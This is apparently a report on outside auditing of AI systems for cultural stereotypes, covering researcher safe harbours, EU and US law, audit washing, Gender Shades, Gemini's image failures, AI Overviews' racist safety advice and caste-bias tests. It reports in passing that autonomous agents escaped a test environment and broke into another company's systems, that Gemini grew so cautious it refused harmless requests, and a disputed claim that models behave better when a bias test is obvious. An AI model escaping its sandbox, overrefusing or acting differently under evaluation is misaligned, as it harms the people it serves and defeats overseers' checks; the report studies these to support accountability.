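Researchers who look for security holes in ordinary software faced similar threats but now have some protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* mentions voluntary company promises, accepted norms for disclosing vulnerabilities, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking that outside tests of AI get comparable protection.

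*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for researchers. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows accepted rules of disclosure. A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account from suspension. Auditors need both, because a company that has promised not to sue could still suspend their accounts halfway through an experiment.

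Anyone caught misusing a system could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies as a researcher, or offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions. They consider companies' own researcher programmes an inadequate substitute because they reach too few people, have too little funding and aren't independent of the company's interests. A company that chooses its auditors can avoid those it expects to be critical.

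*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by Longpre and another group, recommends standard forms for outsiders to report flaws, programmes at each company that accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Sharing would suit reports of cultural stereotypes, since OpenAI's and Google's rewriters flattened many of the same places. The forms would need some adaptation, because a report of a stereotype would have to include a sample of images. One example is enough to prove a software bug, which usually fails in the same way each time.

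Adoption of safe harbours has been partial. SpaceXSI's policy still requires an invitation or written consent for any test that circumvents safeguards. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still listed safe harbours among the steps for policymakers and developers to take. It recommends "targeted" ones that apply only to auditors who follow established best practices and don't free anyone from liability for real harm. Some companies have accepted a narrower commitment in Europe.

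### What European law offers

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, gives outside researchers their best legal route to company data. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group by designating it a "very large online search engine" (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

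It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that it rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that most people use ChatGPT in other ways. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function may qualify as one. They don't discuss the image tool, which is less like search than chat is.

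No standalone image generator seems to be among the services designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. The 25 or so designated services included social networks, shopping sites, pornography sites and search engines, according to a lecture by the social scientist Katrin Weller reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). An AI feature inside one of these services can still be open to investigation. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using the law to study whether the AI summaries in Google's search results harm news sites.

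Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request internal data to study "systemic risks" in the EU or to check whether a company's countermeasures work. A supplementary law (a delegated act) has governed the procedure since October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, Ireland's in the case of OpenAI, and must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the company. The company can ask for changes to the request if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data.

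Auditors could use this route to request the usage data that would show how often people see a stereotype. But the request must concern a systemic risk. The Act doesn't list cultural misrepresentation as one, but it does list negative effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, so a researcher could argue that demeaning images of Roma or of Muslims contribute to discrimination in Europe. An audit of how ChatGPT portrays Papua New Guinea would be harder to justify, because the risk has to arise in the EU. An audit of flattering clichés about Switzerland would be harder still. How broadly the law applies will depend on the regulator's decisions on such requests.

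Article 40(12) lets researchers, including non-profit groups, use publicly accessible data on a service's interface without going through the full vetting procedure. This works well for social media, where anyone can read a public post. But a chatbot's answer normally appears only to the person who asked, so it is unclear what data the right covers, or whether it would protect an auditor who sends thousands of prompts to the chat window.

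Designated services must also publish yearly assessments of their own risks and reports by outside auditors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as legalistic, long and hard to understand, and introduces a searchable library of them. OpenAI's future reports will be worth searching for mentions of culture or ethnicity, because a risk the company has acknowledged in writing is easier to ask about.

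The EU's AI Act regulates models instead of platforms. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can include image generators, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The summary helps auditors guess where a stereotype came from, but it is too general to let them check the training images. The Act gives independent researchers no right to test a model.

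Developers of the most capable models have further duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The legal definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so it doesn't exclude cultural harms. But the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation.

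Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them for good-faith testing or for publishing the results. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but the evaluators must apply to the company and study systemic risk. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that signatories must also assign responsibility for checking their own risk management and report the results to the board or a similar body, but can choose how to organise the checks.

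### What American law offers

American law offers less to an auditor of cultural portrayal. Some rules require audits of particular uses of AI, such as hiring software in New York City. California's SB 53 covers the most advanced models in general, but it requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents". Because the definition is limited to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, as Goyal and colleagues explain, it would not cover a system that portrayed every African as poor.

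By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three main proposals before it for regulating frontier AI. The news site Transformer reported that each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to stop dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. As reported, all three are about dangerous models and give the main role to the government, so a researcher who studies stereotypes would probably gain no right of access from them.

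Without a legal right of access, outside auditors need the company's invitation, even after a serious failure. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could answer only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. If a company can set such conditions after a break-in, a researcher studying how its models represent cultures has little bargaining power.

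### Deep access for a few auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and more than 40 others, is the most developed proposal for replacing such improvised arrangements. It would have independent organisations check what leading developers claim about safety and security. Auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, which might include a model's internals, records of its training and the minutes of decisions. They would disclose their financial ties and wait a set period before moving to or from a job in the industry.

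The proposal ranks audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. The best current practice reaches this level. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

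The proposal doesn't list cultural misrepresentation as a risk. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. Stereotypes could count as unintended behaviour, because they are errors that can harm other people, or as social phenomena, because their effect builds up over millions of images. But an auditor who also has to check defences against cyberattacks and model theft is unlikely to spend much time on stereotypes such as a snowy Finland.

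The proposal would give deep access to a limited number of accredited organisations, whose full reports might go only to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, with a summary for the public. Cultural audits mostly need shallower access for many more people, including people from the cultures shown. Restoring access to rewritten prompts through an API would help these auditors more than letting them read a safety committee's minutes. The two kinds of access could coexist, and a safe harbour broad enough to include research on bias would help smaller auditors without any accreditation scheme.

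### The companies' objections

Companies resist giving outsiders more access mainly to protect trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues add that people have used even ordinary APIs to work out how a model is built, extract pieces of its training data, find ways around its safeguards, and train a rival model on its answers (distillation). These risks are real, but they depend on what the auditor asks for.

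Urman and colleagues have published more than 26,000 rewritten prompts from OpenAI's and Google's systems, along with the original requests. This lets others check their analysis, but a competitor could also use such pairs to train a rewriter. If that was xAI's worry, it could have left the rewritten-prompt field blank for most customers and kept it for approved researchers who agreed not to publish the full text. Others would then find it harder to check the results, though the researchers could partly make up for this by publishing word counts and a small sample.

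Records of what users ask are more sensitive, because people tell chatbots about their health, their families and their faith. An auditor who wants to know how often users ask for pictures of Egypt doesn't need to read those details. In a secure research environment, the auditor's software can analyze the logs on a computer that the company or a trusted third party controls, and only totals that pass a privacy check leave that computer. The auditor still has to trust that the company supplied complete logs, though a regulator with the power to inspect them could reduce the need for that trust.

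Gomez and colleagues discuss three such safeguards for auditors who examine catastrophic risks from inside a company: different levels of access for different people, "clean rooms" for the most sensitive material, and limits on how long and how fast auditors can use it. They acknowledge that technical information makes an audit better but increases the risk of a leak, and that keeping the work in-house reduces that risk but makes the auditor less independent. Tiered access also suits outside researchers. Anyone could receive rewritten prompts and notice of changes to a model, vetted researchers could analyse logs in a secure environment, and only a few would need to examine the model's internals.

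Security is the strongest reason to refuse access to a model's internals, since a thief who copies the weights has the whole model, but it is a weak reason to refuse a researcher more queries. Goyal and colleagues suggest negotiating over the different resources, so that a company that won't open its model could offer additional data or computing power instead. This trade might work well for a study of stereotypes. At SpaceXSI's list price, 100,000 images cost $4,000, and a company could waive the fee without revealing anything it doesn't already sell to customers.

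## From published findings to changes in the systems

Better access helps auditors find faults, but it doesn't oblige a company to fix them. Most external audits of cultural portrayal end with a publication. Whether the company then changes its system depends on who reads the publication and what they can make the company do.

### Why disclosure isn't accountability

Transparency means that outsiders can get information about a system, while accountability means that someone must answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A court is such a forum, but the readers of an academic paper are not, because the company behind the system doesn't owe them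 an explanation.

In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that people too easily assume that seeing inside a system lets them govern it. Disclosure achieves little when the people who receive it have no power to act on it. A company can also disclose so much that readers miss what matters, and any description goes out of date when the company changes the system. Even when the information is good, individuals are often left to find it, interpret it and work out what to do.

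Disclosure therefore leads to accountability only when someone can judge the information, has a standard to judge it by and can impose a consequence. Urman and colleagues had the skill to analyse the rewritten prompts that OpenAI's API returned, but no rule specifies how often such prompts may mention koalas, and the researchers could do nothing to OpenAI except publish their findings.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compare AI auditing with auditing in finance, health and environmental protection, and conclude that more audits alone won't fill these gaps. They recommend a national incident-reporting system, which auditors would use to decide where to look, an oversight body that accredits auditors, and rules on what a company must do after auditors find a fault.

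An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such arrangements matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors were paid from a central fund, and the researchers spot-checked their readings. They were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories cut pollution. But Gujarat already had a numerical limit and a regulator to enforce it, both of which auditors of cultural portrayal lack.

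### What happened when auditors named companies

The best-known evidence that publicity can lead to changes in systems comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

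*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit (2017 data) | Follow-up (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

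Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies it named had released new versions that narrowed the gaps between groups. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, had error rates close to those it had found for the other three. This suggests that naming a company puts pressure on it, although nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved too. The follow-up also used the same photographs, and a company could have tuned its program to that kind of picture. Amazon disputed the study's methods.

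The follow-up also checked the companies' claims about their repairs. IBM had tested its new version on photographs it gathered itself and reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. In the outside test, the rate was 17 per cent. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the tests differed, but only the outside figure could be compared with the original audit.

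Cultural portrayal is harder to fix than an error rate. Everyone agreed that Microsoft's program should make fewer mistakes, and the auditors could count the mistakes because each photograph had a label, though the labels simplified gender to "male" and "female". In pictures of Egypt, showing fewer pyramids is an improvement only up to a point, and Egyptians may disagree about where that point is.

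A gender classifier also has only two possible answers, so a company can't fix one part of an answer and leave another part wrong. An image generator can stop drawing the pharaohs' headcloth but still put every Egyptian in a desert, and an auditor who counts only headcloths would report a success.

### A law that requires publication

New York City's Local Law 144, the hiring software law mentioned earlier, places legal duties on employers rather than relying on embarrassment. Since July 2023, the city has required them to commission a yearly independent audit of any automated tool that replaces or substantially assists human decisions about hiring or promotion. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

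The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the software selects 30 per cent of Black applicants and 50 per cent of white ones, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

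For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers can't tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to publish that decision. A missing report can mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. A published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer in doubt has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

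The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the state's auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, operators failed to direct 75 per cent of the calls correctly. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

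The city had skilled auditors and an agreed calculation, but no pass mark and almost no enforcement. A law requiring generative AI companies to publish stereotype rates would need both a pass mark and enforcement, or it would probably produce similarly few reports.

### What a transparency score measures

Researchers at Stanford and other universities grade AI developers on how much they disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 yes-or-no questions on topics such as training data, testing and use of the model. In the third edition, published in December 2025, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

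A company scores highly by answering many of the questions outsiders ask, even if the answers aren't reassuring. It can earn a point for publishing a test that its model did badly on. Midjourney's score of 14 means that an auditor who finds a stereotype in its pictures has little published material to help explain it, but it doesn't prove that the pictures are more stereotyped than those from other companies' models. The companies were least open about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

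### Self-audits and audit washing

Companies also publish tests of their own models. In July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and others voluntarily promised the US government that they would test models before release. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten such self-audits of language models, five of them from Anthropic. The self-audits contained 23 evaluations related to social bias and discrimination, 14 of which used public benchmarks.

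In 17 of the 23, the test assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer or started from openly harmful material such as hate speech. In one example from OpenAI, the model was supposed to refuse a request for jokes about a Muslim who uses a wheelchair. Some tests left testers to decide what counted as "harmful". The reviewers found few realistic tasks from education, creative work or public policy.

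Ordinary requests can reveal stereotypes that such tests miss. In earlier research by Shieh and others, a language model wrote a story in which John, a star student, helps Maria, a struggling student who recently moved from Mexico. The user had asked for nothing offensive and the story contained no offensive words, so neither a refusal test nor a toxicity filter would have caught it. One such story proves little, but it is a problem if a model repeatedly makes Maria the struggling student.

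The review covers only what companies chose to publish, and they may test more. Its category of hostile tests is broad because it includes evaluations that fit the description "to varying extents". The models are now old, though StereoTales found stereotypes in stories from far newer ones.

Using a narrow test to support a broad claim is a form of audit washing, in which a company presents a weak or limited audit as evidence that its system is fair or safe. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of the practice in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). A common example is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates and in January 2021 publicised an outside audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the audit had examined only one use of the software, the assessment of early-career candidates.

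An audit can mislead even when its numbers are correct. A near-perfect score on the bias benchmark BBQ, for example, is a real achievement, and a company would be right to report it. It becomes audit washing when the company cites the score as proof that its model doesn't stereotype people. Readers can detect this only if the report states which uses, languages and groups the auditors left out.

### February 2024: Gemini's images of people

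Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the beginning of February 2024. Users soon found that it drew people of varied ethnicity even where this was historically inaccurate, and posted pictures of Native Americans in Viking clothes and Black and Asian people in Nazi uniform (GZERO Media, *AI doesn’t understand race or history*). Google apologised for "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" (AllSides, *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, 2024). It then stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, three weeks after the launch (Phan, *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*).

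The pressure for the decision came from social media rather than from an auditor or regulator. Many critics there accused Google of bias against white people. GZERO Media thinks much of that criticism was in bad faith but that the fault was real. Anyone could check the fault by typing a prompt, so it didn't matter much who had found it or why.

Google gave two causes. It had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for subjects where a range made no sense, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Companies usually disclose less than this, but "tuning" could mean training the model, editing its hidden instructions or rewriting users' prompts, and Google didn't specify which. It also didn't explain why its own tests had missed pictures that users found within weeks.

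The tuning was probably a response to an earlier fault. AllSides carried a report that called the pictures of non-white Founding Fathers and Nazi-era soldiers a possible overcorrection for long-standing racial bias in AI. If so, a crude fix for one fault caused another, and Google responded to the second with an even cruder fix. The suspension also blocked pictures that nobody had complained about, such as one of a Nigerian family at dinner.

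Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive who explained the fault, promised extensive testing before the feature returned. He wouldn't promise an end to "embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results", according to the AI Incident Database. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that the outputs were unacceptable and that the company would change how it launches products.

Google brought back images of people in late August 2024, at first only for paying users and with a new image model, Imagen 3. Outsiders could then resend the old prompts and check whether the Vikings looked Scandinavian. But they couldn't determine what had caused any improvement, because Google had replaced the model as well as changing whatever had gone wrong around it, and outsiders had been unable to test the feature for six months. They also couldn't check whether Google's launch procedures had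 changed.

### August 2026: "I'm alone with an Algerian"

The second case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Much of the coverage attributed them to "Gemini", the name of both Google's models and its chatbot, but the search feature is a separate deployed system.

Google had faced a similar complaint a few weeks earlier, in July, when users noticed that its summary for a question about wanting only a white doctor differed from the one about wanting only a Black doctor. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that Google attributed the answer to particular web pages and noted that the Gemini chatbot didn't give it.

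On 20 August, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) followed up a Reddit user's discovery. When Tangermann and Christian searched for "I'm alone with an African", Google's AI summary advised them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. It gave similar advice about Indians, but suggested a cup of tea when the search was about a Briton.

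Google replied on X the same day, saying that such results were "not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*. It also said that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag, according to Drecksler (2026) in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*. The nationality searches became neutral after the reporters contacted the company, but a search about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach still produced the warning.

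The complaints continued in other forms. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* described screenshots in which the answer about a Muslim recommended leaving or calling 911 if the user felt unsafe, while the answer about an Israeli was markedly different. On 23 August, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches in French. In *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, Saliou (2026) recounts that the answer about an Italian mentioned Italian charm, while the one about an Algerian went straight to the police number. The video went viral three days after Google acknowledged the problem, which suggests the first changes hadn't reached answers in French.

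By 26 August, the French searches had changed too. Hajdari cites a HuffPost report that the same prompts now produced generic replies or requests for more context.

Google's explanation fits the Virginia Beach result, because a flag that reacts to "alone" would go off whether or not the search named an ethnic group. It doesn't explain the cup of tea result, because if "alone" was the trigger, something else must have determined which people prompted a warning. The pattern also wasn't fully consistent, since a search about a Haitian produced the answer that nationality made no difference.

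Saliou extended the test to the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. All three favoured the Western nationalities she tried over several African ones, to varying degrees, and all three presented Roma as dangerous. ChatGPT and Claude answered only after she rephrased the statement as a question. A fault in Google's search software can't explain the answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots, so the models probably contributed, perhaps because they learned from similar text. The journalist's test was not a controlled audit, but it was broader than the two searches that made the news.

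Those two searches got results where careful studies often don't. The French technology site LeMagIT, in *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026), connected the episode with StereoTales, which had already documented harmful associations in models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone can understand a screenshot with a police number in it, while few people will read an analysis of lift between pairs of traits. But a company can stop the output shown in a screenshot without changing the associations that produced it.

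### Checking a repair

After earlier mistakes by AI Overviews, such as advice to put glue on pizza, Google (2024) wrote that it improves its algorithms instead of simply fixing queries one by one, though it also removes responses that break its policies. Outsiders can't see which of these it did in August 2026.

Auditors can test whether Google suppressed only the reported wording. If it did, a paraphrase such as "there's nobody here except me and an Algerian" might still produce a warning, as might the same search in Arabic or one about a group that no journalist had tried. Auditors also need a control, such as "I'm having lunch with an Algerian", which could show whether the system associates Algerians with danger or only reacts badly to the word "alone".

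One clean answer to each search isn't enough to rule out a problem. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) reproduced the warning for Muslims but not for Christians or Hindus, while other users reported warnings for other religions. Mitra, who researches search engines, thinks the results almost certainly vary with place, time and user, and that Google may also be sampling from several possible answers.

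If the warning still appears in 5 per cent of answers after a repair, an auditor who repeats the search ten times has about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, the auditor would need 59 consecutive answers without the warning (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Testing 50 nationalities in two languages this way would take 5,900 searches, spread across places and accounts to cover the variation that Mitra describes. Nobody seems to have run a test of this size before Google changed the answers, so the only records of the earlier answers are screenshots, which don't provide a proper baseline.

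A good test also has to check whether the fix caused new harm. Someone alone with a person who is threatening them should still get the police number, whatever that person's nationality. If a company responded to bad publicity by removing safety advice from every search containing "alone", it would end the scandal but might put people in danger. Similarly, a proper test of Gemini in 2024 would have included both prompts that call for a range of people, such as "a group of doctors", and prompts that don't, such as "German soldiers in 1943". Auditors who publish both kinds of prompt give the company less reason to fix one problem by creating the other.

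Courts can apply stronger pressure than publicity, but they may encourage the same caution. In June 2026, a German court ruled that Google can be held responsible for false information in AI Overviews. The case concerned summaries that allegedly linked two publishers to scams, according to NDTV's *Google Ai Overview* news page. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects answer engines to respond by no longer naming businesses when the information is uncertain. If systems applied the same caution to cultures, one that avoided stereotyping Roma by not mentioning them would also leave out Roma music and history.

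The German case also had identifiable victims who could sue. A summary that portrays Algerians as dangerous names no individual, so an Algerian would usually find it harder to bring a claim. Some countries, including France, punish insults against ethnic groups, but it is unclear how such laws apply to text that no person wrote.

Published findings can lead to crude fixes, so repairs need testing, but auditors should still report faults. The face-analysis companies improved their systems under public pressure without any obvious loss of accuracy for lighter-skinned men, and they had a measure that would have exposed such a loss. Google's critics in both Gemini cases had only pictures or screenshots, with no agreed description of a good result.

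### Who could set the standard

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose a permanent body to develop auditing standards and keep revising them. They argue that fixed standards are worse than insufficient, because competing and outdated rules multiply and companies ignore them. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, image input and an image generator. A standard written for its first version would not have covered most of these changes. Image generators can now put readable text in pictures, so their auditors also have to check for biased language.

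The board would have auditors examine how a company collects data, trains its models and monitors them after release, as well as test the finished product. Manheim and colleagues base the proposal on practices in other industries. Financial auditors see confidential accounts without publishing them, and the US Food and Drug Administration regularly inspects drug makers and publishes the results. Manheim and colleagues hope the board would prevent "safety washing", the equivalent of audit washing for safety claims. They also warn that industries have captured standard-setters before, and that AI companies would have strong reasons to try to influence the board.

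New York's experience suggests that a board wouldn't be enough without enforcement. Employers there had a single official method for calculating impact ratios, but the law still failed because the city rarely checked whether they had used it. A board for AI would need either its own legal powers or a regulator willing to act on its standards.

For cultural portrayal, such a board could set rules for how auditors reach and report a verdict, though it couldn't prescribe the correct picture of an Egyptian street. It might require auditors to publish who judged the images and how much the judges disagreed, and require companies to allow a retest after every claimed fix. Manheim and colleagues observe that the people whom algorithms harm are rarely represented when experts write standards. If the board's members all came from AI companies and Western universities, they could agree on a method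 for counting pyramids in images without asking any Egyptians whether they objected to the pyramids.

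## Audits designed for non-Western settings

Most methods for auditing AI come from North America and Europe. In *WEIRD Audits?* (2025), Aleksandra Urman and two colleagues reviewed studies that audit online platforms. They found that 84 per cent of the studies used Western samples and 65 per cent of the studies' authors had Western affiliations. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) link these figures to a larger gap between where companies and governments deploy AI and where anyone checks it.

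An auditor who uses a Western method in another country also adopts the method's assumptions about which groups to compare, which languages people write in, what population figures exist and who might act on the report. Most of these assumptions can fail in an audit of caste in India.

### Testing for caste

Caste is a hereditary hierarchy in which Brahmins traditionally rank highest and Dalits, long treated as "untouchable", rank lowest. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review published an investigation by Nilesh Christopher, *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*. Working with Jay Chooi, a Harvard undergraduate who researches AI safety, the magazine asked GPT-5 to fill in the blanks in 105 sentences, based on a University of Oxford dataset, with "Brahmin" or "Dalit". GPT-5 chose the stereotyped answer in 80 of them (76 per cent). It almost never refused, while the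 older GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of the prompts.

The magazine also collected 400 images and 200 videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The prompt "a Brahmin job" produced a light-skinned priest in white, while "a Dalit job" produced a dark-skinned man in stained clothes with a broom, often in a manhole. Some images for "a Dalit behavior" showed dalmatians, perhaps because the words look alike. OpenAI didn't answer questions about the findings but pointed the magazine to public information about Sora's training and evaluation.

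The sentence test is weaker evidence than the Sora test. Many of India's sewer workers are Dalits, so a model that completes "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit" may reflect discrimination without endorsing it, and a forced choice can't distinguish the two. Sora still showed the manhole even though its output was less constrained, since a Dalit can have any job.

Requests that don't ask about caste avoid the problem. Dhiraj Singha, whom Christopher interviewed, asked ChatGPT to polish the English in a fellowship application, and it also changed his surname to Sharma, a high-caste name.

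The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes similar tests of Grok, Gemini and Claude. When the author, David Sathuluri, asked Gemini to polish an email that began "My name is Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher", it kept the surname but dropped "Dalit". Claude kept the word in one biography and deleted it from another. These deletions are erasure in the strict sense discussed earlier, because the person described had chosen to state the identity in the source text.

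Grok mostly kept the word. But when asked who does manual scavenging, the illegal practice of clearing human waste by hand, it answered "Ramesh Valmiki". Valmiki is a surname historically tied to communities forced into that work. Gemini and Claude gave other names. Grok therefore did best in the test for erasure and worst in the test for stereotyping. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would have ranked the three systems wrongly.

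Sathuluri gives no sample sizes, so these examples don't show how often such outputs occur. One comparison also changed more than the caste, because the two women had different first names as well as different surnames. Gemini described Sunita Kamble as the founder of a sustainable packaging company and Meena Sharma as a health-technology founder with venture capital.

### Why a race test misses it

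An audit built on American racial groups puts Brahmins and Dalits in the same category. Suppose a story generator gives professional jobs to 80 per cent of characters called Sharma and 20 per cent of those called Kamble. If the auditor's "Indian" prompts use both names equally, 50 per cent of the Indian characters get professional jobs. If white characters get them at the same rate, the audit finds no racial gap, even though a Sharma is four times as likely as a Kamble to get one.

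Software that sorts faces by race can't identify caste, because appearance doesn't reveal it. Auditors have to use surnames, occupations, schools and places, and what these indicate about caste varies across India. Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, tested for bias across every Indian district. Comparing Brahmins with Dalits also leaves out most Indians, who are neither. *DECASTE*, by Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, goes beyond a two-way split between dominant and oppressed castes.

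The American proxy audit described earlier could look up the racial make-up of each surname in census statistics, but India has no equivalent table for caste. Since independence, its census has counted Dalits and tribal groups under official headings but not the other castes. The next census will record everyone's caste, but in an open-ended format. Nair (2026), in *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*, reports a warning that the answers may be unusable, partly because officials have no legal authority to merge different entries afterwards.

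Auditors can still use existing broad categories. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about weddings and other life events in India, and compared the characters with census data. The stories over-represented dominant groups even when the prompt encouraged diversity.

Developers may also pay less attention to biases that few benchmarks cover. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, make this argument from tests of seven language models on nine kinds of bias. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. In one task, the models filled blanks in sentences that either insulted or flattered a group:

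| Type of sentence | Refused, race | Refused, caste |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting (such as "polluted") | 13.6% | 8.7% |
| Flattering (such as "pure") | 3.4% | 1.0% |

When the models answered, they almost always chose the stereotyped group. They had less protection against caste stereotypes than against racial ones, as the argument predicts, but little against either. These results can't show why developers left caste less protected.

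Kumar and colleagues' averages don't support their further claim that models behave well when a question is obviously a test of bias and show their stereotypes when it isn't. When asked outright which of two groups should get a job or authority, the models refused 16 per cent of the time and chose the stereotyped option in 98 per cent of the remaining cases. In the less obvious task of completing sentences, that figure was lower, at about 82 per cent. It is safer to conclude that a model's score for caste bias depends heavily on the task, so one test isn't enough to measure it.

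According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, no binding rule in India requires developers to audit their models for caste bias, so OpenAI could leave the magazine's questions unanswered without breaking any such rule.

### Local people as testers

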